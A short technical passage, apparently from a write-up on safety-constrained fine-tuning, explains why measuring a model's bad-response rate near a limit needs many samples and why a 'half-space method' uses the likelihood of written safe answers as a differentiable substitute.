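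Testing whether a given setting is acceptable also takes many responses, especially when its rate of bad responses is close to the limit. Projection has to test such settings because the nearest acceptable point normally lies on the boundary, where the rate equals the limit. A developer needs about 38,000 responses to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. At 512 tokens per response and 10,000 tokens per second, one test takes 32 minutes.

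The search would need many of these tests. Finding which way the boundary slopes by changing one weight at a time would take 18.9 million tests for the adapter alone, or more than 1,000 years on that GPU. The answer would be valid only near the current weights and for the kinds of prompt in the test.

The half-space method avoids this search by using a differentiable substitute score, the likelihood of written safe answers. One backward pass gives the gradient of that score with respect to every weight.
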